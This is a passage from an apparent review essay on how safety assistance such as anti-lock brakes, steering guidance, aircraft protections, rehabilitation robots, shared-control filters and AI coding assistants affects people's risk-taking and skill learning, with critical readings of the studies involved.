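Anti-lock brakes were a good test of Wilde's theory. They keep the wheels turning during hard braking so that the driver can still steer, and they do nothing the rest of the time. In Munich, researchers randomly assigned taxi drivers to cabs with or without anti-lock brakes, so cautious drivers could not choose the cabs with better brakes. *Improved safety through improved technical measures* reports the results, using accident data from 1981 to 1983 and data on driving behaviour and attitudes from 1985 and 1986. The researchers identified six ways in which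 drivers compensated for the brakes. For example, some drove less attentively because they felt safer, and some overestimated how safe they were in certain conditions.

Evans reports in *Antilock Brake Systems and Risk of Different Types of Crashes in Traffic* that the two groups of taxi drivers had similar crash rates overall but different types of crash. The crashes that the brakes apparently caused were less severe than those they prevented, so the brakes probably reduced harm. These results are good evidence of behavioural adaptation, but they don't support the prediction that adaptation cancels the whole benefit. The behavioural data came from a later period than the accident data, so they cannot show why the earlier crashes happened.

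*An investigation of behavioural adaptation to airbags and antilock brakes* (1997) also studied taxi drivers and found that those with anti-lock brakes followed the vehicle ahead more closely.

Evidence from ordinary drivers is weaker. Mazzae, Garrott and colleagues (2001), in *NHTSA Light Vehicle Antilock Brake System Research Program Task 7.1*, measured the speed of cars on Ohio roads with a laser gun and used their licence plates to identify those with anti-lock brakes. Cars with anti-lock brakes were slightly faster at each site, but the difference was not significant on wet or dry roads. They concluded that drivers do not adapt to anti-lock brakes in real traffic. That conclusion is too broad, because the researchers measured only speed, while the taxi drivers also became less attentive and left smaller gaps.

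Mazzae and colleagues also describe a closed-course experiment in which people who had practised with anti-lock brakes and been told their benefits drove faster and braked later than people with ordinary brakes and no explanation. A telephone survey from the same research programme suggests why drivers on public roads might behave differently. Many did not know what anti-lock brakes did or whether their own car had them, and people are unlikely to take more risks because of a system they don't know about.

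Crash statistics alone can't settle whether drivers come to depend on a safety system. Evans, who worked for General Motors, studied seven of its models that gained anti-lock brakes as standard in 1992. On wet roads, cars with the brakes were about 32% less likely to hit the vehicle ahead, but about 30% more likely to be hit from behind. A car that stops sooner gives the driver behind less time to react, so it can be hit from behind more often even if its own driver's behaviour hasn't changed.

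### Does steering guidance make people drive faster?

Petermeijer's lane-keeping experiment held the car at a constant speed, so it could not detect this kind of adaptation. Timo Melman, Joost de Winter and David Abbink let drivers choose their speed in *Does haptic steering guidance instigate speeding?* (2017). In a simulator, 24 people drove a 1.8 m wide car along a curved, 13.9 km road. Cones marked a lane 2.2 m wide, and a red dot appeared on the screen whenever the car hit one. The researchers asked participants to drive as they normally would and to hit as few cones as possible.

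Each person drove under four conditions. Three were no guidance, continuous guidance, and bandwidth guidance, which acted only when the car was about to reach the cones. The fourth was continuous guidance that weakened above 125 km/h and disappeared at 130 km/h. Before each test, participants practised for about six minutes and heard how the guidance worked.

| Average result | No guidance | Bandwidth | Continuous | Continuous, fading at high speed |
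|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 105.7 km/h | 108.3 km/h | 113.3 km/h | 106.4 km/h |
| Time above 125 km/h | 9.8% | 13.4% | 23.8% | 5.3% |
| Time outside the lane | 7.2% | 3.9% | 3.4% | 3.3% |
| Workload (0 to 100) | 47.8 | 42.2 | 32.8 | 33.3 |

Participants drove significantly faster with continuous guidance than without it. The increase was 7.6 km/h, and because braking distance grows with the square of speed, the car would need about 15% more distance to stop.

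Bandwidth guidance was inactive 84% of the time and helped drivers stay between the cones. Average speed with bandwidth guidance was between the speeds with no guidance and with continuous guidance, and did not differ significantly from either. The experiment therefore can't show whether bandwidth guidance prevents the increase in speed seen with continuous guidance, only reduces it or makes no difference. This makes it weak evidence for Melman and colleagues' conclusion that bandwidth guidance prevented speeding.

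The fading guidance gave a clearer result. This guidance was the same as ordinary continuous guidance for 95% of the driving time, and 14 of the 24 participants never went fast enough in the test to feel it weaken. Average speed was still almost 7 km/h lower than with ordinary continuous guidance. Participants had felt the guidance disappear during practice and knew they would lose it if they drove too fast.

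This suggests that people adapt to what they expect a system to do, even when it is doing nothing. That matters for occasional assistance, because most of the time drivers have little but their expectations to guide them. A driver who believes emergency braking prevents every collision may follow more closely than one who knows its limits, even if the braking has never activated for either of them.

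Driving faster with guidance was not necessarily more dangerous while the guidance worked, because participants with continuous guidance stayed in the lane better than without it and usually had more time before they would cross its edge. The danger comes when the guidance fails or cannot handle the road. The researchers included a sharp curve near the end that was physically impossible to follow above about 125 km/h. The two largest errors in the curve, 1.4 m and 0.6 m from the lane centre, came from drivers with continuous guidance, one of whom entered it at 135 km/h. But lane keeping in the curve did not differ significantly between the four conditions.

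Not all experiments have found that drivers adapt to steering guidance. Melman and colleagues cite a study by Mars and others that found no significant difference in speed between 12 people with continuous guidance and 12 without it, though a real difference could easily go undetected in groups that small. They also cite a 2010 field study by Breyer and others, in which drivers used a system that corrected their steering only when they crossed a lane boundary. When the researchers switched it off after prolonged use, they found no harmful aftereffects. This is encouraging for occasional assistance, but it doesn't show that people drive cautiously while the system is on.

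### Emergency braking on real roads

Melman and colleagues report evidence that drivers adapt more to systems they notice. For example, they adapt more to a night vision display than to electronic stability control, which helps prevent skids and is rarely noticeable. If this holds generally, drivers should adapt less to emergency braking than to continuous guidance.

Cars with collision warnings and emergency braking hit the vehicle ahead 49% less often than cars without them, according to a 2025 report from the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety, which brings together carmakers and the US road safety agency. The reduction was 46% for model years 2015 to 2017 and 52% for 2021 to 2023.

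These figures already include any change in how people drive. If drivers relied on emergency braking so much that they cancelled its benefit, cars with and without it would have similar crash rates. But the figures do not rule out smaller changes. Suppose the system would prevent 60% of these crashes if people drove as before, but drivers who have it get into dangerous situations about 28% more often. Crashes would then fall to 0.40 × 1.28 = 0.51 of their old number, which is also a 49% reduction. The figures also cover only one type of crash, and drivers who take more risks may have more crashes of other types, such as running off the road.

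Cars with emergency braking also differ from those without it in other ways. UDV, the accident research organisation of Germany's insurers, cites a survey for 2023 in which up to 28% of German cars had active braking systems, rising to as much as 54% in the upper mid-range and luxury classes and among SUVs. People who buy these cars may drive differently from others, so researchers need to compare similar cars and drivers.

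The evidence is less favourable for partial driving automation, in which the car steers and controls its speed while the driver supervises. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US organisation funded by insurers, reported in 2024 that studies of Nissan and BMW cars had found no convincing evidence that partial automation prevents crashes beyond those the cars' other safety features already prevent.

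De Winter and colleagues describe several signs that drivers rely too much on such systems. In one of the first fatal crashes involving a partially automated car, the car drove into the side of a truck after the driver had ignored several alerts to put his hands on the wheel. In an experiment by Radlmayr and colleagues, people whose automation had been completely reliable braked later in an emergency than people whose automation had worked half the time or who drove manually. Carmakers reported almost 400 US crashes involving automated driving technologies between July 2021 and May 2022, but we can't tell whether these cars were more dangerous than others without knowing the distance driven.

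Partial automation gives drivers much more opportunity to become dependent than emergency braking does. A driver who looks at a phone while the car steers itself will usually come to no harm, and may look away for longer next time. With emergency braking alone, a driver who looks away for that long will soon drift out of the lane. The crash figures are consistent with this explanation, but they don't prove it. Cars with partial automation usually have emergency braking too, which leaves fewer crashes for the automation to prevent. Drivers also use partial automation mostly on motorways, where crashes are already rare for the distance driven.

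### Missed and false interventions

A safety system can miss a danger or act when there is none. In 2001 Joachim Meyer, who studies how people respond to warnings, distinguished two kinds of dependence that correspond to these errors. Reliance means taking no precautions while the system is silent, and compliance means acting on its warnings.

Drivers rely on a warning system when they don't check for a car in the next lane because the warning light is off. They comply with it when they see the light and stay in their lane. A driver who relies on the system may cause a crash if it misses a car, and drivers will learn to ignore the light if it often comes on for no reason.

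Emergency braking acts without the driver's cooperation, but drivers can often override it by pressing the accelerator, and many can switch it off before a trip. False interventions can therefore lead drivers to do either. De Winter and colleagues report that some drivers avoid assistance such as lane keeping because they find it annoying or think it works badly.

People's willingness to respond to alarms and their willingness to trust silence also affect each other. In an experiment by Stephen Dixon, Christopher Wickens and Jason McCarley (2007), 32 students did a tracking task while an automated aid helped them monitor a system for faults. Missed faults mainly made participants less willing to rely on the aid's silence. False alarms made them less willing both to respond to its alarms and to trust its silence, and harmed their overall performance more than misses did.

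### Why most interventions may be false

Designers can't easily avoid false interventions when danger is rare. Suppose that 1 moment in 1,000 is dangerous, and a system acts in 99% of dangerous moments and 1% of safe ones. In 100,000 moments, it gives these results:

| | System acts | System stays silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| No danger | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,098 | 98,902 | 100,000 |

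Only 99 of the 1,098 interventions, about 9%, are justified. This share is far below the 99% detection rate because there are 999 safe moments for each dangerous one, so even a small error rate produces many false interventions.

By contrast, the system is almost always right when it stays silent, since only 1 of the 98,902 silent moments is dangerous. A driver who used this system every day would learn to rely on its silence and distrust its interventions, even though it catches nearly every danger.

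Reducing the false alarm rate raises the share of justified interventions much more than improving detection does. If the system acted in only 0.1% of safe moments, about half of its interventions would be justified. Perfect detection with the original false alarm rate would leave that share at about 9%.

A false alarm rate of 1% would be intolerable in a real car, because a system that judged the situation once a second would intervene falsely about 36 times an hour. For someone who drives 300 hours a year, the rate would have to fall to about one in a million to produce only one false intervention a year. But if that driver meets a real emergency only once in ten years, there will still be about ten false interventions for each justified one, so again about 9% of interventions will be justified.

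Drivers may see even fewer interventions as justified, because a cautious system also takes over some stops that they would have managed alone.

Obeying a system that is usually wrong can still make sense. If 9% of interventions are justified, there are about ten needless ones for each justified one. Letting the system act is worthwhile if a missed danger does more than about ten times as much harm as a needless intervention. A collision usually does far more harm than ten moments of unnecessary braking, unless the braking itself causes a crash.

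The ground proximity warning system warns pilots that they are about to fly into terrain. Wiener and Curry reported that crashes of this kind fell dramatically after the United States made the system mandatory in 1974. Pilots often complained about its frequent false alarms, but Wiener and Curry judged it very favourably on balance.

They also described crews who responded wrongly to both false and genuine alarms. In 1976, an airliner was about to lift off at Denver when its stall warning activated. Its airspeed and attitude were normal, and both pilots had experienced false stall warnings before, but they abandoned the take-off. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway, injuring some passengers. In 1978, an airliner approached Rochester, New York, much too fast. The captain continued despite three ground proximity warnings, and this aircraft also overran the runway.

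The Denver crew had only a moment to decide, and Wiener and Curry thought the crew probably had little choice but to treat the warning as real. This case shows that false alarms do not always make people ignore the next warning. At Rochester, nothing in the account suggests that the captain ignored the warnings because of earlier false alarms. The US National Transportation Safety Board attributed the accident to his complete lack of awareness of the aircraft's speed and performance.

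Designers can reduce false interventions by requiring stronger evidence of danger, but the system will then act later and may miss more real dangers. Wiener and Curry noted that engineers were also planning smarter alarms that would filter out obvious errors. They warned that operators might find the logic too complex to check and come to rely on it too much.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when ice crystals blocked its airspeed sensors. In the A330's normal mode, the flight control computers prevent the aircraft from stalling, even if a pilot pulls the control stick all the way back. When the airspeed readings became inconsistent, the autopilot disconnected and the computers switched to a mode without this protection. A message about the change appeared on a display, and one of the co-pilots read part of it aloud.

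According to the final report (2012) by the BEA, France's air accident investigation bureau, the other co-pilot, who was flying, pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed from 35,000 to about 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but neither co-pilot mentioned it. The aircraft hit the Atlantic less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people aboard.

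The warning also went silent while the aircraft was still stalled, because the measured airspeed had become so low that the computers rejected the data they needed to detect a stall. It started again when the pilot pushed the nose down and the readings became valid. A crew relying on the warning could have concluded that pushing the nose down, which was the correct action, was making things worse.

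The accident shows that a single sensor failure can create an emergency and also disable the protection the operator needs in it. The BEA listed, among the possible reasons why the crew did not respond to the warning, that the change of mode was hard to understand. But we can't conclude from the accident that the co-pilot pulled back because he was relying on the stall protection. The BEA also considered that he might have thought the aircraft was flying too fast, or that misleading steering cues on his display might have influenced him. Neither co-pilot had trained for manual flying at high altitude, so they may have lacked the necessary skill even if automation had not made them dependent.

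### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed after an automatic function, MCAS, activated when it should not have. MCAS was designed to move the tail's horizontal surface to push the nose down when the wing's angle to the airflow became too high. It operated only during manual flight with the flaps retracted, and pilots would rarely encounter it in normal service.

MCAS used only one of the aircraft's two angle sensors at a time. On 29 October 2018, the sensor it was using on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta gave readings about 21 degrees too high. According to the final report by Indonesia's transport safety committee (2019), MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down, and the captain countered it more than 20 times. He then handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were too small, and the aircraft dived into the sea, killing all 189 people aboard.

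Boeing had not described MCAS in the pilots' manual and had assumed that a crew would recognise the unwanted movement and correct it within seconds. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing's tests of this assumption had not included the other alarms that a faulty angle sensor would trigger. The Lion Air crew had to deal with a false stall warning and conflicting speed and altitude readings while MCAS was acting.

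A different crew had flown the same aircraft with the same fault the day before. Helped by a third pilot in the cockpit, they switched off the electric motor that moved the tail surface and completed the flight. Their success shows that recovery was possible, but it is not evidence that most crews would recover under pressure.

On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed after a similar false reading, killing 157 people. Boeing had already issued instructions for dealing with the fault. According to the Ethiopian investigators' preliminary report, the crew switched off the motor but could not move the tail surface by hand. The flight data recorded later electric movements of the tail surface, which suggest the crew had switched the motor back on. MCAS then pushed the nose down again.

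These crashes show how dangerous a false intervention can be when it is strong, repeated and hard to identify. They are weak evidence on whether people gradually learn to resist a system that intervenes falsely, because the Lion Air crew did not know that MCAS existed. MCAS also differed from most occasional assistance because Boeing added it to make the aircraft handle as certification rules required, rather than to correct pilots' mistakes.

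Boeing later changed MCAS to compare both angle sensors and stay off when they disagree. It now also acts only once each time the angle becomes too high, and pilots can overcome it with the control column. The comparison makes a false intervention much less likely, but a faulty sensor can now leave pilots without MCAS. The crew must then know that it is off and be able to fly without it.

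## Can people learn a skill while a machine keeps them safe?

Most of the pilots and drivers in the studies described so far had learned to fly or drive before they used the assistance. A beginner who has it from the first lesson may never learn the skill. Assistance could let the beginner practise for longer and attempt harder tasks, or it could do the part that the beginner needs to learn. As with the endoscopists, only testing the beginner without assistance can show which has happened.

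### The guidance hypothesis

In 1984, Alan Salmoni, Richard Schmidt and Charles Walter reviewed experiments on how feedback affects learning movements. Researchers already knew that people improve faster during practice if they hear their score more often. But almost none of the experiments had tested people later without feedback, so it was unclear whether feedback had improved learning or only performance during practice. In the few experiments with such a test, people who had received less feedback did worse in practice but better a few days later.

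This pattern led to the guidance hypothesis, which is that frequent feedback or help improves performance while it lasts but can make people perform worse once it is removed, because they come to rely on it.

*Optimizing Feedback Utilization in Motor Skill Training* (Schmidt and Shapiro, 1988) describes a test with 72 students. Each student made 140 attempts to move a slide along a track, reversing direction twice, in exactly one second. One group saw their time after every attempt. The other three groups saw a graph of their recent times after every 5, 10 or 15 attempts, so they got the same information, but later.

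| Students saw their times after | Average error during practice |
|---|---|
| Every attempt | 22.3 ms |
| 5 attempts | 31.8 ms |
| 10 attempts | 48.4 ms |
| 15 attempts | 52.1 ms |

Ten minutes later, in a test without feedback, the groups did not differ significantly overall. After two days the order had reversed. The average error was 25.6 ms for students who had waited for 15 attempts and 50.6 ms for those who had seen every time at once. (One sentence in the paper attaches these two figures to the opposite groups, but it contradicts itself and the rest of the text.)

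Schmidt and Shapiro suggest that students who had to wait for their times learned to judge their own movements, so they could tell when they were drifting away from one second. The results fit this explanation, because the groups differed in how far their average was from the target but not in how consistent they were. In another of their experiments, however, students who saw their time after every third attempt did not do significantly better two days later than students who saw it every time.

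People in this task could hardly tell how well they had done until someone told them. A driver can see the lane, so losing a machine's feedback should matter less. But de Winter and Dodou argue that guidance can still distract drivers from learning to use what they see.

Physical help can have the same effect as feedback. In *Effects of physical guidance and knowledge of results on motor learning* (1994), Winstein, Pohl and Lewthwaite had people move a lever to a target angle without seeing it. For one group, a block stopped the lever at the target in 83% of practice trials. For another, the block appeared in half of the trials at first and in 16% by the end. According to de Winter and Dodou, people were perfectly accurate when the block was there. Without it they got worse, especially in the heavily guided group, and the gap was largest after a night's sleep and when the target moved. Less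 guidance was better than more, but because both groups had some, the study doesn't show whether none would have been best.

The block resembles a safety filter because people could not push past it. But it marked the target, so people who relied on it never had to learn where the target was. A safety filter marks the edge of the safe area, so a beginner who relies on it still has to find the way to the goal but may never learn where the danger begins.

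De Winter and Dodou based their case for bandwidth guidance partly on a driving-simulator experiment by de Groot and colleagues. People without a driving licence practised staying in the centre of a lane. For one group the seat vibrated when the car was more than 0.5 m from the centre, for a second it vibrated when the car was closer than that, and a third had no vibration. The first group kept their lane better than the second, both during practice and in later tests without the vibration, which supports signalling errors rather than success. The experiment is weaker evidence that learners need any signal, because the first group's advantage over the third shrank in the later tests.

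### Does guidance from a robot help?

A robot can guide a learner's whole movement, and researchers have tried this, with mixed results, on stroke patients relearning to reach or walk. *Task-Based Hybrid Shared Control for Training Through Forceful Interaction* (Fitzsimons, Kalinowska and colleagues, 2019) cites several studies in which people learned moderately more with robotic guidance than by practising alone. Guidance was especially effective when the task was hard for the learner or the patient was severely impaired. It also cites studies in which guidance interfered with learning, and others in which patients gained no more from a robot than from the same amount of therapy with a person.

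A 2018 meta-analysis found that robotic therapy produced small but significant improvements over usual care. Some patients receive robotic sessions on top of their usual therapy, so part of the benefit may come from extra practice.

Some robots enlarge a learner's errors instead of guiding the learner. In 2010, Milot and colleagues found that guidance worked better for less skilled people in a timing task, while enlarging errors worked best for people who were no longer novices. De Winter and Dodou cite another 2010 study, in which people learned to steer a simulated vehicle better when a robot guided them only as needed than when the guidance was fixed. These findings fit the guidance hypothesis if help is useful mainly while a learner cannot yet do the task.

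### Slacking

A robot that helps too much can also reduce the work a patient does. *Robotic Technologies for Hand Recovery After Stroke* defines "slacking" as a slow, automatic reduction in effort when movement errors are small. Because slacking is automatic, even a well-motivated patient can do it.

*Neuromotor recovery from stroke* describes a model in which a person's effort on each attempt depends on the previous effort and the previous error. A simple version is:

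next effort = *f* × last effort + *g* × last error

The number *f* is slightly below 1, so effort fades unless an error renews it. This fading is the "forgetting" in the model. The number *g* is how strongly the person responds to an error.

For example, suppose that lifting an arm to a target takes 10 units of force, and that the error is the amount by which the force falls short. Let *f* be 0.9 and *g* be 0.4. A person practising alone settles at 8 units, because 0.9 × 8 + 0.4 × 2 = 8. Now a robot starts to add whatever force is missing. The arm always reaches the target, the error is always zero, and each effort is 90% of the one before:

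| Attempt | Person's force | Robot's force |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 7.2 | 2.8 |
| 3 | 6.5 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 5.8 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 5.2 | 4.8 |
| 11 | 2.8 | 7.2 |

A therapist who watched only the arm would see eleven perfect movements. If the robot then stops helping, the person's next effort is only 2.5 units, but it rises to 5.3, 6.6 and 7.3 on the following attempts in response to the errors. In this model, slacking wears off quickly. The lasting harm is that the patient did less of the work the training was meant to provide.

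Engineers can reduce slacking by making the robot, like the person, carry over only part of its last force to the next attempt. *Review of control strategies for robotic movement training after neurologic injury* describes robots that adjust their help from one attempt to the next with a similar rule. If the robot in the example keeps half of its last force and adds half of the last error, the person settles at about 6.7 units and the robot at 1.7, which leaves a shortfall of 1.7. If the robot keeps all of its last force instead, it gradually takes over the whole task.

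"Assist-as-needed" control works much like bandwidth guidance. *Model Predictive Control-Based Assist-as-Needed Strategy for Reducing Motor Slacking in Robot-Assisted Rehabilitation* explains that the robot helps only when performance falls below an acceptable level.

There is some evidence that slacking harms recovery. According to *A structural causal model for robot-assisted upper-limb neurorehabilitation*, Casadio and Sanguineti fitted a model of this kind to data from a clinical study and found that patients who slacked more had smaller gains in movement. That is a correlation, and patients with worse injuries might both slack more and recover less. *Robotic Technologies for Hand Recovery After Stroke* identifies only two clinical trials in which robotic therapy did significantly worse than the comparison. One used an early version of a walking robot that did nothing to prevent slacking.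 In the other, a robot moved patients' wrists while the patients stayed passive.

Slacking is not inevitable, though. *Performance-based robotic assistance during rhythmic arm exercises* describes two patients who trained with a robot programmed to give more help if their movements became less smooth. The robot's help did not increase over five trials, but two patients and five trials are too few to show that this approach prevents slacking in general.

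If the model is right, occasional assistance should cause little slacking in ordinary control, because the person still sees and corrects ordinary errors. However, it removes the largest errors, which would otherwise teach the person to keep further from danger.

### The lunar lander experiment

Broad and colleagues tested whether people learn under safety-aware shared control, using the algorithm that blocks or replaces a pilot's input. Twenty people flew a simulated lunar lander with a game controller, firing the main thruster with one joystick and the side thrusters with the other. A flight succeeded if the lander crossed a green line without crashing.

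Participants flew the lander in three environments. The first was open space above the ground. In the second, round obstacles crossed the screen one at a time at the lander's height, and in the third, two fixed obstacles left only a narrow passage. Each person made 60 flights, ten with assistance and ten without it in each environment. Ten randomly chosen people flew unassisted first in each environment, and the other ten flew with assistance first.

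People succeeded in 96.0% of assisted flights and 38.5% of unassisted ones (p < 0.005). The difference in control may be even larger, because some unassisted flights counted as successes although the lander was moving fast and tilted when it crossed the line. In the open environment, successful unassisted flights ended at an average of 23.6 m/s and 45.5 degrees from upright, compared with 7.9 m/s and 2.7 degrees for assisted flights.

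Broad and colleagues interpret the higher success rate as greater control skill. But the algorithm was flying part of the time, so the rate shows what the pilot and the algorithm could do together. To find out what people had learned, they compared the unassisted flights of the two groups:

| Environment | Unassisted flights first | Unassisted flights after assisted ones | Significance |
|---|---|---|---|
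| Open space | 67% | 77% | p > 0.05 |
| Moving obstacles | 35% | 44% | p > 0.05 |
| Narrow passage | 0% | 18% | p < 0.005 |
| All | 34% | 46% | p = 0.06 |

(The two overall rates average 40%, slightly more than the 38.5% reported for all unassisted flights, and the paper does not explain the difference.)

The overall difference falls just short of statistical significance, but the result for the narrow passage stands out. Ten people each attempted it ten times without assistance and failed every time, while people who had first flown it with assistance succeeded in almost a fifth of their unassisted attempts.

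Broad and colleagues conclude that assisted practice "translates to skill retention when the assistance is removed", but their experiment shows only that assisted practice is better than no practice. People in the second column had already made ten flights in the same environment, while people in the first column had made none there, although they may have flown in one of the others. Almost any practice might have produced the difference, so the result doesn't show that assisted practice is better than unassisted practice.

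A third group could have settled this by making two sets of ten unassisted flights in each environment. If 46% of their second ten flights had succeeded, assisted practice would have been safer than ordinary practice but no more effective. The narrow passage offers weak evidence that assistance helped people learn, since nobody there succeeded in any of their ten unassisted attempts. But people can improve for some time before they first succeed, so we don't know how those participants would have done in ten more unassisted attempts.

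The word "retention" is also too strong. Broad and colleagues report no delay between the assisted and unassisted flights, so people may simply have remembered, a few minutes later, to approach the passage slowly. In Schmidt and Shapiro's experiment, the effect of delayed feedback was absent after ten minutes and large after two days. An immediate test can therefore miss an effect of training, and it could also detect one that fades within days.

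### A comparison with unassisted practice

Fitzsimons and colleagues made the comparison that is missing from the lander experiment. Todd Murphey worked on both studies, and their methods are closely related. In the Fitzsimons study, a person moves a robot by hand while a computer repeatedly checks whether the person's push would help with the task. The robot allows pushes that would help and cancels the others with an equal and opposite force. It never supplies the right movement itself, so people can still fail.

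They tried two rules for accepting a push. One was the inner product test from the lander algorithm, which requires the push to agree broadly with the computer's solution. The other required only that the push bring the task closer to completion, and it rejected pushes much less often.

In two studies with 68 people in total, Fitzsimons and colleagues report that people who trained with the robot gained more skill than people who practised unassisted, and had better short-term retention. They also tested the trained group again after a week. The robot automatically intervened less with skilled users and more when people were doing badly.

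This is better evidence than the lander experiment that a filter can teach. It does not settle the question for safety filters, because this filter used information about the goal. When the robot rejected a push, the person learned that the push was wrong for the task. A rejection by a safety filter means only that the push was dangerous, which may not help the person find a better one. People could also still fail with the robot, whereas the lander algorithm took over near obstacles to prevent failure.

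### Practice at recovering from danger

Drivers whose cars correct every skid don't practise skid recovery. Similarly, the lander pilots could watch the algorithm steer away from an obstacle but had no chance to do it themselves. After ten assisted flights, a pilot may approach a passage well but still not know what to do when the lander is drifting into a rock.

Mistakes also help people learn motor skills. Fitzsimons and colleagues cite a 2000 study by Thoroughman and Shadmehr as evidence of this. They also cite a 2009 study by Lewek and colleagues, in which patients did better when their movements could vary than when a robot enforced one strict pattern. A pilot who doesn't notice that the filter has corrected a mistake can't learn from it.

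None of this has been tested in the lander. Broad and colleagues counted successes. A test of recovery would instead start each person close to an obstacle and moving towards it, and measure whether they could avoid hitting it without assistance. People who had practised with the algorithm might do worse on this test than people who had practised without it, even if they succeeded more often on complete flights.

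But Broad and colleagues point out that some tasks are too dangerous or difficult for a beginner to practise alone. Their example is learning to balance in an exoskeleton, a powered frame worn on the body, where a fall could injure the wearer. In such cases, they write, safety assistance "becomes a requirement". If the only alternative is no practice, people who have not practised are the right comparison group after all.

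Assistance can also give a beginner more practice at everything except recovery. Successful assisted flights through the narrow passage lasted about 30 seconds, so ten of them gave a pilot about five minutes of practice. If a beginner without assistance crashed after eight seconds each time, ten attempts would give 80 seconds of practice, all at the start of the route.

The reply is weaker for the lander, because crashes in a simulator hurt nobody. People also managed the open environment unassisted about two thirds of the time, so they could have started there. The reply is also weaker for ordinary driving, which people learned before automatic braking existed. It is strongest for machines that a beginner cannot control at all and that have no good simulator. Even for those machines, it justifies assistance at the start of training but does not explain how the person will later learn to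 recover.

### Learning with help from AI

Recent experiments with AI assistants do compare assisted with unassisted practice. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied 52 programmers, most with at least four years of experience, as they learned Trio, a Python library unfamiliar to them. The study came from a fellowship programme at Anthropic. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two tasks and could search the web. Half, chosen at random, also had a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, which could write a complete solution if asked. Afterwards everyone took a quiz without AI.

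Programmers who had used the assistant scored 4.15 points lower out of 27 (0.74 standard deviations, p = 0.010). That is about 15% of the available points, though the paper gives 17%. These programmers were not significantly faster, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the people who had the assistant by how they used it:

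| Use of the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Had it check and fix their code repeatedly | 4 | 24% | 31 min |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
| Asked for code with explanations | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Had it write code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |

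The range is wide, but people chose how to use the assistant, and those who asked for explanations may have been more curious or more able to begin with. Each row also covers only two to seven people. The methods in the table are worth testing in an experiment that assigns people to them at random.

The unassisted group ran into more errors, a median of three per person compared with one, and had to solve them alone. The groups' quiz scores differed most on debugging, which is finding and fixing faults in code. Shen and Tamkin had not planned that analysis, but the result is consistent with people learning to recover from errors by making them. Of these results, it is the closest parallel to a filter that prevents near-accidents.

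Other studies that Shen and Tamkin cite found that people lose the benefits of AI when they stop using it. In an experiment by Wu and colleagues, people wrote better posts, emails and performance reviews with generative AI, but the improvement did not carry over to tasks they then did alone. Wiles and colleagues found the same for consultants without technical training who used AI for data science, and compared the AI to an exoskeleton. These results show that people learned little from the help. Shen and Tamkin's result goes further, because their assisted group learned less than people who had no AI.

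Assisted practice did help in the lander experiment, but that study made a different comparison. Broad and colleagues compared assisted practice with no practice, while Shen and Tamkin compared practice with and without AI. The tasks also differed in difficulty. Of the 26 unassisted programmers, 22 finished both tasks, whereas nobody in the lander experiment got through the narrow passage without either assistance or earlier assisted practice. Assistance may do more for learning when people would make no progress without it. One of Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies counts somewhat against this explanation. Only 60% of its unassisted group finished in time, yet that group still scored much higher on the quiz than the group with AI. But the pilot had just 20 participants, and people who don't finish a programming task can still learn from the part they did.

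Like the lander experiment, the programming trial measured only short-term learning. The quiz came straight after the tasks, and the whole session lasted about an hour, so the trial can't show what people would remember a month later or whether the assisted group would catch up once they used the library at work.

The chat assistant also differed from occasional assistance. It answered whenever a programmer asked and could do the entire task, so it was closer to continuous guidance, or to full automation for the four people who had it write everything. An AI version of occasional assistance would step in only to stop something harmful, such as a command that would delete a company's data. The programmer would still make and fix ordinary mistakes, practice that Shen and Tamkin's assisted group went without.

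## How can occasional assistance be designed and tested to preserve skill?

Assistance that intervenes only to prevent harm lets operators keep practising their ordinary tasks, but its design affects how much they practise recovery. Designers choose the limit at which it intervenes, what it does then, how it informs the operator and how it returns control. Researchers have tested some of these choices for safety and comfort, but much less often for their lasting effect on skill. Recommendations for most of them are therefore partly inferred from related experiments.

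### Where to set the limit

The latest that assistance can intervene is the last point from which a safe action still exists. Chaubey and colleagues built their filter on this principle, with an allowance for disturbances. A larger margin is safer, but it gives operators less practice at recovery.

Designers could choose the margin by recording skilled operators in a simulator without assistance, then running the filter on the recordings to see when it would have acted. Suppose the recordings of a robot arm contain 200 close approaches to an obstacle, and the operators recovered from 190 and collided in the other 10.

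| Margin | Collisions the filter would prevent | Recoveries it would take over |
|---|---|---|
| 20 mm | 10 of 10 | 60 of 190 |
| 10 mm | 10 of 10 | 15 of 190 |
| 5 mm | 7 of 10 | 2 of 190 |

In this example, 10 mm is the best of the three margins. It prevents as many collisions as 20 mm and leaves operators 45 more recoveries to practise on. But the recordings can't show how operators would behave if they knew the filter was there, so designers would have to test the margin again with the filter running.

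### Whether to warn, block, correct or take over

A warning preserves the most practice because it leaves the whole recovery to the operator. But it has to come early. Suppose an arm moves at 20 cm/s and needs 2 cm to stop. If the operator takes 0.8 seconds to react, the arm travels 16 cm first, so the warning must sound when the arm is 18 cm from the obstacle. A filter that reacts in 0.05 seconds can wait until the arm is 3 cm away. In a cramped workspace, an alarm set at 18 cm would sound almost constantly. Warnings therefore suit dangers that develop slowly, in line with Bainbridge's advice to match the response to the speed of the failure.

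Blocking is the form of assistance with the best evidence for teaching. That evidence comes from studies by Fitzsimons and colleagues, but their robot had information about the goal, which a pure safety filter lacks.

A filter that corrects the input does part of the recovery itself. Oh and colleagues compared small corrections with last-moment overrides, but did not test what drivers could do afterwards without a filter.

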